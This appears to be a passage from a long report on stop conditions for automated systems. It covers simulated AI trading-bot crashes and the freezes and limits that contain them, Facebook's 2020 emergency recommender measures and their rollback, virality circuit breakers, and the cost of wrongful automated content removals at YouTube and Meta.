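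The freeze worked well because it acted early. At the simulation's noise level, its threshold worked out to a fall of roughly 0.2% in a minute. The first few sales triggered it, so most of the remaining orders never reached the market. Hard limits were slower because an agent had to lose money before they triggered. With hard limits alone, the price still fell at least 5% in 6% of the headline runs.

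The source check had no effect in the two shocks without a headline. It also depends on how reliable the second source is. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, the false headline still caused a fall of at least 5% in 88% of runs.

#### Why the exchange pause missed the fall

The exchange pause never began in the 300 headline runs, which covered all three models with 200 or 400 agents. The simulated pause uses the same 5% price band as the US rule, and the band moves down with the recent average price.

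For example, if the price falls evenly from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average drops to $96.80 and the bottom of the band to $91.96, so the share loses 8% without reaching the bottom of the band. In the outside crash, the pause began about twice per run and reduced the fall only from 17.3% to 12.9%.

#### False stops

Wang and Saxena also ran the freeze in calm hours, when every stop was false. The table shows how many times an hour it halted 400 agents.

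| Model | Threshold of three standard deviations | Threshold of five |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.6 halts | 0.2 halts |
| Gemini | 2.4 halts | 1.5 halts |

Gemini agents had more false stops because they traded more and their own orders moved the price. Since each freeze lasted ten minutes, they could have spent up to 24 minutes of each hour unable to trade. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations would have lowered that maximum to 15 minutes. The looser threshold reduced protection only slightly. Combined with the hard limits, it kept the largest fall within 1.5 percentage points of its level without agents.

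Under the break-even rule, these false stops may be acceptable for a long-term investor, who loses little by waiting ten minutes, but they could be very expensive for a market maker, which makes money by constantly offering to buy and sell.

#### Stopping and selling

The hard limit stops an agent from trading after a 3% loss. A stop-loss order triggers at the same loss but sells the agent's shares. When Wang and Saxena replaced the hard limit with a stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

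Each sale lowered the price, which pushed other agents past their 3% stop-loss threshold and made them sell too. In the simulation, selling 300 shares lowers the price by about $0.12 in calm trading and up to $0.60 in turbulent trading. In the most turbulent trading, five agents selling 300 shares each at once would lower the price by about $3, enough to trigger the stop-loss of any agent that had bought at $100.

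An agent that stops trading does not push the price down further. But with both the freeze and the stop-loss orders in place, the price still collapsed in all 150 runs of the outside crash, because the stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze.

A stop-loss can be sensible for one investor whose sales are too small to move the price, but it becomes dangerous when many bots hold the same share and use similar thresholds. A designer who considers only one bot at a time would miss this problem.

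#### Limits of the simulation

The main weakness of the simulation is that the other traders know exactly what the share is worth. They keep buying below $100, so the price recovers once the agents stop selling. In a real crash, nobody can be sure whether a falling price is a mistake, and buyers may stay away.

The simulated share is also thinly traded, and it would take more agents to crash a larger market. In a market five times as deep, a crash took 1,500 agents. Wang and Saxena note that this is only about 1% of the AI-run accounts that the broker Robinhood reported in September 2026. But those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same share and follow the same model.

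The basic setup probably overstates the danger from a given number of bots, because real bots run on different schedules. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a fall of at least 5% in only 13% of headline runs, while 600 agents did so in 97%.

The finding that the controls limit crashes is more reliable than the estimates of crash size. Wang and Saxena tried 15 versions of the market, with changes such as faster decisions, fewer buyers and a mixture of models. In every version, the freeze and hard limits together kept the fall within 1.1 percentage points of what it was without agents. However, all the agents were subject to the same freeze. If only some brokers adopted it, the other bots could keep selling.

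The simulation does not test software faults like Knight's. Its agents made bad decisions, but their orders went out as intended. Records of real failures are better evidence about such faults.

### How many firms have these controls

Nobody appears to have published a count of trading firms with working kill switches. ESMA found that most investment firms in its review had built pre-trade controls into their trading, but that practices varied and were not always robust.

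The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered a sample of firms that trade with their own money. Linklaters' *FCA finds shortcomings in algorithmic trading controls* reports that the sample was ten firms and that their compliance with RTS 6 varied significantly. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations with two firms to make sure they improved.

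In a survey of 230 US bank staff by the software and information company Wolters Kluwer (2026), about 34% said kill switches were the area of AI risk their bank was least prepared for, and 38% said it was reporting AI failures to regulators. Together these make up the 72% in American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, a figure Wang and Saxena repeat. But a bank can be least prepared in an area and still have some controls there. The survey was also about AI models in general, so it is weak evidence about trading bots.

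### What a stopped bot leaves behind

A kill switch can cancel orders that have not yet traded, but it can't undo trades. When Knight disconnected its router, it held about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. This limit is mainly a reason to stop sooner. At the average pace at which those positions grew, a stop after one minute would have left about $150 million, which is much easier to close without moving the market.

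Stopping part of a linked trade can create a new risk. In May 2018, a Citigroup desk needed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the same price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they were above its size limit. According to the PRA, staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two and bought 2 million shares before the market closed, without making the matching sale. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

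The size limit worked as intended, but it turned a trade with no market risk into a loss. Firms can avoid this by linking such orders in their software, so that a stop applies to both or neither. The same problem arises when a stop blocks a hedge. A person may then need to complete the hedge while the bot is off.

A stop could also trap investors in a share whose price should fall. Wang and Saxena tested this by cutting the share's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their investors did worse than if they had held on. With the freeze and hard limits, the price settled at the new value, but this result also depends on other traders knowing what the share is worth.

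The objection about liquidity is harder to answer. The FCA calls algorithmic trading firms a major source of liquidity in many of the most active markets. If their bots all stop at once, buyers may disappear just when sellers need them. In the simulation, halving the number of traders who buy below $100 doubled the outside crash from 9.2% to 18.4%, even with no agents present. Freezing those buyers along with the sellers could therefore do more harm than it prevents.

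How much a kill switch disrupts the market depends on what triggers it. A limit on one bot's orders, position or losses usually stops only that bot, and competitors can take its place. A fall in the market price can stop every bot that uses the same rule, including those that were working properly. A price-based freeze is therefore much better suited to bots that trade for ordinary investors than to market makers. For a market maker, the safer triggers are signs that its own program has failed, such as duplicate orders, an unexplained position or a price feed that has stopped updating.

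## What happens when a platform damps or pauses its recommender?

Damping a recommender probably reduces the spread of the targeted content, judging by Facebook's emergency changes around the November 2020 US election. It also reduces the reach of many harmless posts. The evidence that it changes people's opinions is mixed. The recommender may keep learning while it is damped or paused, so it can behave differently afterwards.

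Platforms rarely switch a recommender off, because the app would have little to show. The nearest substitute is a chronological feed, which lists the newest posts first. A platform can instead damp only one kind of content, such as posts that its software predicts will incite violence. It can also hold back a single post that is spreading unusually fast. If the trouble began with a new version of the ranking, engineers can restore the old one.

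### Facebook's emergency measures

Before the 2020 U.S. election, Facebook prepared 63 "break-glass" measures, temporary changes for emergencies. Some altered the ranking of posts, while others limited groups or comments. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a draft by staff of the congressional committee that investigated the attack, lists when Facebook switched some of them on and off, and the table shows six.

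| Measure | On | Off | Restored | Off again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the boosting of links from new or unknown websites (the "virality circuit breaker") | 9 Oct | 10 Dec | Not listed | – |
| Demote posts in proportion to the predicted chance that they break rules on hate speech or violence | 20 Oct | 3 Dec | After 6 Jan | 25 Jan |
| Stop boosting posts from groups that Facebook would not recommend | 20 Oct | 7 Dec | After 6 Jan | 5 Apr |
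| Stop recommending political groups | 20 Oct | Never | – | – |
| Demote posts containing keywords about voter fraud | 5 Nov | 30 Nov | 6 Jan, for a different false claim | 30 Jan |
| Demote low-quality news and boost high-quality news | 7 Nov | 10 Dec | 13 Jan | 16 Feb |

The proportional demotion had no single threshold. A post with a 5% predicted chance of breaking the rules lost 5% of its ranking strength, and a post with a 60% chance lost 60%. This avoids treating a post at 49% very differently from one at 51%, but it slightly penalizes a huge number of harmless posts. Suppose 1,000 posts each have a 5% chance of breaking the rules, and demotion cuts their reach by 5%. The total reach lost would equal the normal reach of 2.5 harmful posts and 47.5 harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful post does at least 19 times as much damage as a harmless one does good.

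Facebook based the timing partly on measured signals. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen (2021), then the company's vice president for integrity, writes that Facebook responded to signals such as spikes in reported content and turned some measures off gradually as those signals returned to earlier levels. According to the committee draft, one internal metric for violence and incitement rose by as much as 45% after voting ended. It had returned to its pre-election level by the beginning of December, and Facebook set 8 December as its target date for withdrawing the measures.

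The platform withdrew several of its changes in steps. It cut the news-quality change to 75% strength on 1 December, 50% on 3 December and 25% on 8 December, and ended it on 10 December. A gradual restart lets engineers reverse it if the harm signal rises again, although ten days gave them little time to notice a rise.

According to the committee draft, Facebook withdrew at least 34 of the 63 measures. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), based on an internal spreadsheet, reports that it withdrew as many as 22.

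#### What the signals missed

While the violence measure was falling, the Stop the Steal movement was growing in Facebook groups. Its first group gained about 361,000 members in less than a day before Facebook removed it. About 320 more groups had appeared by the end of November, and Facebook acted against only 43 of the groups it counted.

Facebook had no rule against claiming that the election had been stolen. Staff tracked the tens of millions of views that the most popular claims received, but only for information. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the team behind the break-glass measures, proposed a group to study the problem. The draft quotes his later complaint that Rosen refused because even a study would "create momentum and expectation for action".

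Facebook's leaders also discussed a senator's request to keep the protections until Georgia's runoff election on 5 January. They held that the measures were for national events that could overwhelm the company's normal processes. On 6 January a crowd broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the election result, and Facebook began restoring measures while police were still securing the building.

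Rosen calls it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook handled these measures, and the dates alone can't show that the rollback contributed to it. The committee's staff thought poor moderation and inconsistent policies mattered more than recommendation algorithms. But the restart rule was clearly flawed because it relied on signals that left out the claims drawing people into the new groups.

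### Did less misinformation spread?

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed evidence. A team of academics and Meta employees traced about a billion posts that US adults reshared between July 2020 and February 2021. About 12.1 million of these were reshared at least 100 times, and fact-checkers working with Meta rated about 114,000 of those false.

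Daily views of the false posts fell from about 50 million in July to almost none just before the election. Views jumped the day after the election, fell again in late November, and rose in December as Facebook withdrew the measures. The number of false posts that reached 100 reshares increased about tenfold in early to mid-December.

The December increase is better evidence than the earlier decline that the measures had worked, because interest in politics does not usually surge a month after an election. The decline began about three months before the first measures in the table, so something else must explain much of it. González-Bailón and colleagues suspect that Facebook had been tightening its moderation generally. They also point out that the jump after election day came while the measures were in force. Either the measures did not fit the new false claims, or Facebook could not keep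 up with those claims.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset of link views. They classified more than a thousand news sources as trustworthy or untrustworthy, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and tracked weekly views for a year. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower (for example, 7.6% instead of 10%).

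Their study period includes almost five weeks when the news-quality change was off, so that change can't explain the whole drop. Measures that Facebook kept may account for some of it. The two datasets can also show different trends. Users started 89% of the false posts that González-Bailón and colleagues studied, and most users' posts contain no links. A count of links could therefore stay low while false posts from ordinary users increased.

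Neither analysis has a comparison group, since Facebook applied the measures to the whole country. A surge in false claims after the election could also have hidden part of the measures' effect. Evidence from outside Facebook is less encouraging. González-Bailón and colleagues cite a study by Bandy and Diakopoulos that found minimal effects from the news-quality change.

### A chronological feed as the fallback

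The emergency measures also complicate the best-known test of a chronological feed, which Andrew Guess and colleagues published in *Science* in 2023. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, they gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and compared them with users who kept the ranked one. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarizes the results.

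On Facebook, the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds. A chronological feed would therefore be a reasonable fallback if a recommender were promoting abuse, but a poor one if it were spreading misinformation. Participants also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on TikTok and YouTube, which also use recommenders. The experiment found no significant effect on political polarization, knowledge of the election or turnout.

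Bagchi and colleagues object that the ranked feed in this experiment was not Facebook's usual one, because the company changed it with emergency measures partway through. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or about 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's count by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%.

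That calculation probably overstates the correction, because the drop that Bagchi and colleagues found began almost six weeks into the 13-week experiment. If the measures reduced untrustworthy content by 24% for only the remaining seven weeks, the gap without them would have been about 32%. Both figures are rough, because the two studies define untrustworthy content differently and the measures may also have affected the chronological feed. By either estimate, the ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed.

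Guess and colleagues acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. But *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* points out that none of the original papers from the Meta collaboration explicitly mentioned the break-glass measures. Guess and several other team members later worked with González-Bailón on the 2024 study, which examines the measures directly. That study says the academics asked Meta for more details about the measures but received none.

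The finding on polarization is harder to correct in this way. It comes from comparing a chronological feed with a ranked feed that Facebook had temporarily cleaned up, so it doesn't rule out that the usual feed affects people's attitudes more.

Damping one kind of content may change attitudes more than replacing the whole ranking. In a ten-day experiment on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, researchers used a browser extension to vary how much hostile and anti-democratic political content 1,256 volunteers saw. Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* reports that polarization rose when people saw more of this content and fell when they saw less. This does not directly contradict the Facebook results, because the experiment was on a different platform in a different year, and people who volunteer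 to install such an extension may not be typical.

### What damping costs

Facebook's main argument against keeping the measures was that they also affected harmless posts. One of them targeted "deep reshares", posts that reach a user through a chain of two or more people. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist estimated that controlling these would reduce political misinformation in links by 25% and in photos by half. But the control applies to every deep reshare. A company spokesman told NPR that Facebook used it sparingly because it also reduced "completely benign speech", according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021).

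In a related test among the *Science* experiments, some users saw no reshared posts. Iyer reports that these users saw less content from untrustworthy sources but also less political news, and there were signs that they knew less about current events. Their polarization did not change significantly.

Facebook measured the effects of a daily limit on how many people a user could invite to groups. According to its assessment, which the committee draft quotes, lower limits cut confirmed invitations by 16–29%, new memberships by 3–5% and the number of groups active each day by 1–2%. Facebook found no statistically significant effect on the results that staff cared about most.

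An average like this can hide a benefit concentrated in a few groups, because slowing a few hundred dangerous groups would barely change the figures for all of Facebook. According to the same assessment, the limit blocked invitations from 400 people in the first Stop the Steal group on 4 November and from 250 the next day. The limit was also easy to evade. In groups linked to the movement, 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations, and some got around the limit by using several accounts.

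Facebook decided to keep the invitation limit for emergencies. In February 2021 its Growth team "urgently" asked to end all the measures on groups because they were reducing growth. Engadget had reported in December 2020 that some employees wanted to make the news-quality change permanent.

#### A stop without a restart rule

Facebook later damped news for years. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) covers 5.2 million posts from 40 US news organizations. Average reactions, such as likes, fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, although the organizations did not post less. Over the same period, reactions to 21 non-news pages, including sports leagues and shops, rose by 78%. Relative to those pages, reactions to news therefore fell by about 88%.

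The comparison with non-news pages makes it less likely that Facebook users had just become less active. Talaga and colleagues also found that visits to some of the same organizations' websites stayed fairly stable, which makes a separate fall in interest in news less likely too. Because the study estimates visibility from reactions, the true fall in views could be larger or smaller.

While Meta damped all news, reactions fell most for low-quality sources but also fell for high-quality ones. After Meta ended the policy in January 2025, reactions to news rose again, especially for low-quality sources.

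### Virality circuit breakers

A virality circuit breaker holds back individual posts that spread very fast. Ellen Goodman, a professor at Rutgers University, proposed the idea by analogy with stock markets. In July 2020, a video promoting hydroxychloroquine as a Covid-19 cure reached 20 million views on Facebook in 12 hours before the company removed it.

Goodman and Kornbluh (2020), in *How social media platforms could flatten the curve of dangerous misinformation*, suggested a specific threshold. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation*, a reprint of the article, sets out how the breaker would work:

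1. The platform counts interactions with each post, such as shares and comments.
2. If a post gets 100,000 interactions within 12 hours, the platform blocks further sharing. People can still view the post, and anyone who tries to share it sees a message that it is under review.
3. A person checks whether the post breaks the platform's rules.
4. The platform removes the post if it does and allows sharing again if it does not.

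Goodman and Kornbluh chose the threshold by looking at the 300 most successful new posts from public Facebook pages in 12-hour periods. It would catch roughly the top 0.01% of such posts, but they warn that it would often be too high, especially for posts from unreliable websites.

When a post is spreading exponentially, the timing of the block greatly affects how many views it prevents. If views of the hydroxychloroquine video had doubled every hour, it would have had about 310,000 views after six hours. Blocking it then would have prevented more than 98% of the views it had gained by the twelfth hour.

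#### Is fast spread a good trigger signal?

How fast a post spreads is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether the post is false. González-Bailón and colleagues found that misinformation spread more slowly than other content. About 194,000 posts in their data reached a million views, and their percentages imply that fact-checkers had rated no more than about 600 of these (0.3%) false, compared with 0.9% of all posts with at least 100 reshares.

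The true share is probably higher than 0.3%, because Facebook was demoting posts that fact-checkers had rated false, which kept some of them from reaching a million views, and fact-checkers never reviewed most posts. But if 0.3% is even roughly right, nearly all the posts that such a breaker held would be harmless. Under the break-even rule, a correct hold would have to prevent more than 300 times as much harm as a false hold causes. A false hold may only delay a harmless post by an hour or two, so this is plausible for a video that promotes a dangerous treatment, but much less so for an exaggerated political claim. Holding back an urgent public warning, however, could itself be dangerous.

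The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed a narrower breaker in the same week as Goodman and Kornbluh's article. Platforms would stop recommending trending coronavirus posts that showed known signs of misinformation, and would label and quickly check them. Requiring those signs as well as trending status could greatly increase the share of justified holds. If the signs appeared in 60% of false posts and 3% of others, that share would rise from 0.3% to nearly 6%. But a new kind of false claim may show none of the known signs.

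#### Evidence that breakers work

Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2022), in *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation*, simulated circuit breakers with a disease-spread model fitted to 10.5 million tweets about false claims from the 2020 election. A breaker could reduce misinformation by itself, but it worked best at settings platforms would be unlikely to adopt.

The simulation then combined mild versions of several measures. A breaker covered 5% of content, started two hours after a post began to spread and made that content 10% less viral. After four hours, the platform removed a fifth of the slowed content. Warnings made users 10% less likely to share misinformation, and accounts with large followings faced a ban after three strikes. Together these measures reduced misinformation substantially. Users might respond to a real breaker in ways the model can't capture,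 for example by sharing screenshots instead.

Facebook was already testing a breaker when Goodman and Kornbluh's article appeared in August 2020. The company launched the version in the table on 9 October with a threshold of "100x" and changed it to "25x" two weeks later, presumably to make it act sooner. The committee's list does not include any measured effect. In September 2024, Bagchi and colleagues wrote that the public still did not know the exact effects and timing of most of the 63 measures.

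### When the recommender learns from the stop

Many recommenders keep training on what users do during an intervention, so they can be different afterward, unlike a trading program with fixed rules.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. A large short-video platform tried to reduce late-night use by boosting videos in which celebrities told viewers to get some rest. The boost ran between 1 and 5 a.m. for a week and applied only to a randomly chosen group of users.

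Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% compared with users who did not get the boost, and overall use rose by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended. Luo, Yao and Zhang explain the result as follows:

1. Before the campaign, the recommender underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it got little evidence that it was wrong.
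2. The reminders put celebrities in front of these users, and many responded well.
3. The recommender learned from those responses and showed them more celebrity content after the campaign.

Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the increase. The explanation is less certain, but changes in the platform's later recommendations support it. A simple novelty effect should also have faded once the reminders stopped.

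This campaign added content, but most stop conditions take it away, so damping could cause the opposite problem. If a platform hides a topic for a month, the recommender collects few reactions to it and may keep underestimating interest after the platform lifts the restriction. Harmless posts on the topic would then stay hard to find.

Engineers could reduce this risk by leaving data from the emergency out of training, or by restoring a copy of the model saved beforehand. Both options discard information about real changes in what users want, and those changes may be considerable after an election or a disaster. A platform could also exempt a small random group of users from the intervention and compare them with other users for several weeks after it ends. That would show whether the recommender had returned to normal, but it would leave the exempted users exposed to the harm.

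### The automatic stops that platforms already use

Platforms routinely stop new versions of their recommenders during testing. In a staged rollout, engineers first release the new version to perhaps 1% of users. They compare these users with others on several "guardrail" measures, such as crashes, loading time and visits. If a guardrail gets much worse, the system ends the test and returns everyone to the old version. Otherwise, engineers extend the release to 10%, then 50%, then everyone.

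These tests have nearly everything a good stop condition needs. Suppose a faulty version would cost a platform $1 million a day if everyone used it, and the fault takes two days to detect. Releasing it to everyone would cost $2 million, while releasing it to 1% of users would cost $20,000. A false stop only delays an update, and the fallback is the version the other 99% are already using. Airbnb's rule for ending trials and Meta's test monitors both work this way.

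The same systems could monitor harm to users, but they mostly track crashes and engagement, partly because they can detect even a small rise in crashes fairly reliably. Suppose a test has a million users on the new version and a million on the old one, and 1% of users normally experience a crash. If the new version raises that rate by a twentieth, about 10,500 of its users will experience a crash instead of 10,000. That difference is about 3.5 times the typical random variation.

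Suppose one user in 10,000 suffers some serious harm, and the new version raises that rate by a fifth. With a million users in each group, there would be 120 cases in one and 100 in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in about one test in eleven. To detect the increase reliably, the platform would need more than four million users in each group and a way to count the cases.

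Harm can also spread between the groups. If users of the new version share more abusive posts, their friends on the old version will see those posts too. Both groups then see more abuse, so the comparison underestimates the harm. Iyer notes a similar problem in the chronological-feed experiment, where participants still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked.

Slow harms are even harder to detect. Luo, Yao and Zhang argue that standard online experiments miss effects like the one they found, because those experiments usually measure only users' immediate responses.

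Statistics can't be the whole explanation, because some signs of harm are common and easy to count. Facebook could count tens of millions of views of false election claims, yet it did not connect that count to an automatic action. Commercial incentives probably matter too. A crash costs the platform money, while a stop that reduces harm may also reduce use, which was the Growth team's complaint about Facebook's limits on groups.

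The choice of guardrail also determines which changes count as failures. In the sleep-reminder campaign, a guardrail on total use would have raised no alarm, because total use went up. A rule to end the campaign if late-night use increased could have stopped it within the week.

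## What do wrongful removals show about the cost of false stops?

Even an accurate stop rule causes many false stops when it acts millions of times a day, and most of them are never discovered. A platform can reduce false stops by requiring more confidence before it removes a post, as Meta did in 2025, but it then leaves up more harmful posts. Users suffer most of the harm from both errors, although the platform chooses the balance between them.

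Automated moderation works much like the stop conditions in trading. A classifier, a program trained on examples, scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule. If the score passes a threshold, the platform blocks the post, and the author can appeal. The score is the trigger signal, and the appeal serves as a restart rule. Moderation is poor evidence about fallbacks and safe states because it stops a person's post rather than an algorithm. It is much better evidence about false stops because it produces many of them and appeals reveal some.

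### How a small error rate becomes millions of blocks

Suppose users publish a billion posts a day, and 5 million of them break the rules. A classifier catches 80% of the rule-breaking posts and wrongly blocks one harmless post in 2,000. It would correctly block 4 million posts a day and wrongly block about 500,000. One block in nine would be a mistake, adding up to more than 180 million wrongful blocks a year.

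Those numbers are invented, but the result is close to what Meta reports for Facebook and Instagram. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one removal in ten was wrong, and wrongful removals were less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced that quarter. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean at least 20 million wrongful removals in three months.

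Suppose the platform raises its threshold, so that it wrongly blocks half as many harmless posts but catches only 70% of the harmful ones. Each day it would spare about 250,000 harmless posts and miss another 500,000 harmful ones. By the break-even rule, the change is worthwhile only if a wrongful block does more than twice as much damage as a missed violation. This could easily be true of mild insults and false of terrorist recruitment, which is a reason to set a separate threshold for each kind of violation.

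### YouTube in 2020

Before the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube's software flagged suspicious videos for human reviewers, who cleared millions of them each quarter. The pandemic kept many reviewers from working. YouTube could limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle, or let the software remove videos without a human check. YouTube explains in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) that it chose the second option, knowing that the software would remove some harmless videos.

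Removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter of 2020 to 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. This is a rise of 87%, though YouTube called it "more than double". The table combines these figures with what YouTube reported about appeals. The last two rows are upper limits, because YouTube said only that fewer than 3% of removals were appealed.

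| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About half as many as in the next quarter | Under 3% of removals |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | Up to 43,000 | Up to 170,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | Up to 0.7% | Up to 1.5% |

Removals less than doubled, but reinstatements rose about fourfold. If the error rate among the first 6 million removals stayed the same, the extra removals were more than three times as likely to be reversed. This usually happens when a platform lowers its removal threshold, because the additional posts it removes are the ones its classifier flagged with the least confidence.

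This natural experiment is flawed because the pandemic also changed what people uploaded. YouTube also mostly stopped giving strikes, which count toward penalties on a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. A creator who loses a video without getting a strike has less reason to appeal, so the number of appeals probably understates the increase in mistakes.

YouTube said it had knowingly accepted lower accuracy in removals for suspected violent extremism or danger to children, where it thought missed harm was worst. Removals in those categories more than tripled.

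Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI Enforcement Went Too Far, YouTube Plans More Human Review* (2020, in Chinese) reported, from an interview in the Financial Times, that by September 2020 YouTube planned to return to more human review. YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, still defended the software, pointing out that 44% of the removed videos had no views and more than 70% had fewer than ten. These figures measure how quickly the software acted, and the 44% includes any harmless videos it removed before anyone saw them, along with the dangerous ones.

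### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

YouTube reinstated half of the videos whose owners appealed, but at least 97% of removals drew no appeal, so that rate may not hold for removals overall. If owners appealed 3% of removals and half of those appeals succeeded, at least 1.5% of removals were wrong and at least 1.5% were right. The true error rate could be anywhere from 1.5% to 98.5%.

The people who appeal are not a random sample. People who are sure they are in the right are more likely to appeal, which pushes the reversal rate above the error rate. But people who broke the rules also appeal, hoping to get lucky, and many people with a good case never appeal.

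The same caution applies to figures from the EU, where the Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge moderation decisions. *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (European Commission, 2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Users can also take disputes to outside settlement bodies, which reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

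Some outside rulings provide little evidence about whether a post should have been removed. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the settlement bodies, reports a large number of default decisions in its *Transparency Report* (2026). In these cases, the centre ruled for the user because the platform never sent the disputed content, though the platform may still have been right to remove it.

Appeals are more useful as a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, show that

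wrongful removals ≥ (1 − *ε*) × *R*

where *R* is the number of removals that the platform reversed on appeal, and *ε* is the share of those reversals that were not really admissions of error, such as goodwill gestures. This holds however few people appeal and whoever they are, because a missing appeal can only make the minimum too low.

Suppose a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. It has missed its target unless it made more than 36% of the reversals for reasons other than error. This check doesn't require anyone to review a sample of posts. However, Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, have not tried the method on real data, and the platform must have set a target beforehand, which the Digital Services Act does not require. A low number of reversals also doesn't show that the platform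 met its target, because few people may have appealed.

To estimate its error rate, a platform has to recheck a random sample of its decisions. The EU requires large platforms to publish measures of their automated systems' accuracy, such as precision (the share of removals that were correct) and recall (the share of violating content that the system caught). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures for the second half of 2025. The table converts some of them into error rates.

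| Platform | Removals that were wrong | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4% | 48% |
| Instagram | 3% | 27% |
| TikTok | 2.4% | 6.2% |
| X | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| YouTube, user videos | 13.7% | 99.9% |
| YouTube, ads | 3.7% | Under 0.1% |

The platforms reported these figures themselves, and the figures are not a sound basis for ranking them. YouTube probably defined recall differently for ads and videos, because its systems are very unlikely to be almost perfect on ads and almost useless on videos. Facebook also reported 100% accuracy, despite missing nearly half of all violations. Accuracy counts every harmless post left alone as a success, and nearly all posts are harmless, so a system that never removed anything would also score close to 100%.

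### Meta raises the threshold

In January 2025 Meta cut back its automated filtering, the reverse of YouTube's change in 2020. Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said the filters were taking down "a lot of content that they shouldn't", and that the tradeoff was that Meta would "catch less bad stuff". Meta removed millions of items every day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. That estimate excludes its actions against large spam attacks.

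Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company raised the thresholds of its automated systems and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Meta also switched off systems that were making too many mistakes while it worked on them. It focused automatic detection on illegal content and severe violations, and relied more on users to report the rest.

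The table shows results from that report, from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) and from later reports. Its last column shows prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to violating posts, for the category that changed most.

| Period | Mistakes | Violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals may have been wrong | 0.06–0.07% of views |
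| January–March 2025 | Down by half in the US | About 0.09% |
| April–June 2025 | Down by more than 75% in the US since the start | Rose; no figure given |
| July–September 2025 | About 10% of removals wrong worldwide | 0.19–0.20% |
| October–December 2025 | Steady, except when a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals | 0.15–0.16% |
| April–June 2026 | About 9% of removals wrong on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

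#### Did Meta become more accurate, or just remove less?

Meta removed less content in the first quarter of 2025 than in the same quarter of 2024. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and actions against bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Meta had also revised its rules on hateful conduct in January, so the higher threshold may explain only part of the drop in hateful conduct removals.

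SMEX, a digital-rights group, argues that mistakes fell mainly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Social Media Today makes the same point and adds that Meta's own detection of bullying, excluding user reports, had dropped by 20%.

Judging by Meta's figures, the critics seem partly right. The share of removals that were wrong fell from 10–20% to 8–9%. If Meta had kept removing the same amount of content, this would have cut the number of mistakes by 10–60%. A fall of more than 75% would therefore also have required fewer removals, unless accuracy improved much more in the US than elsewhere.

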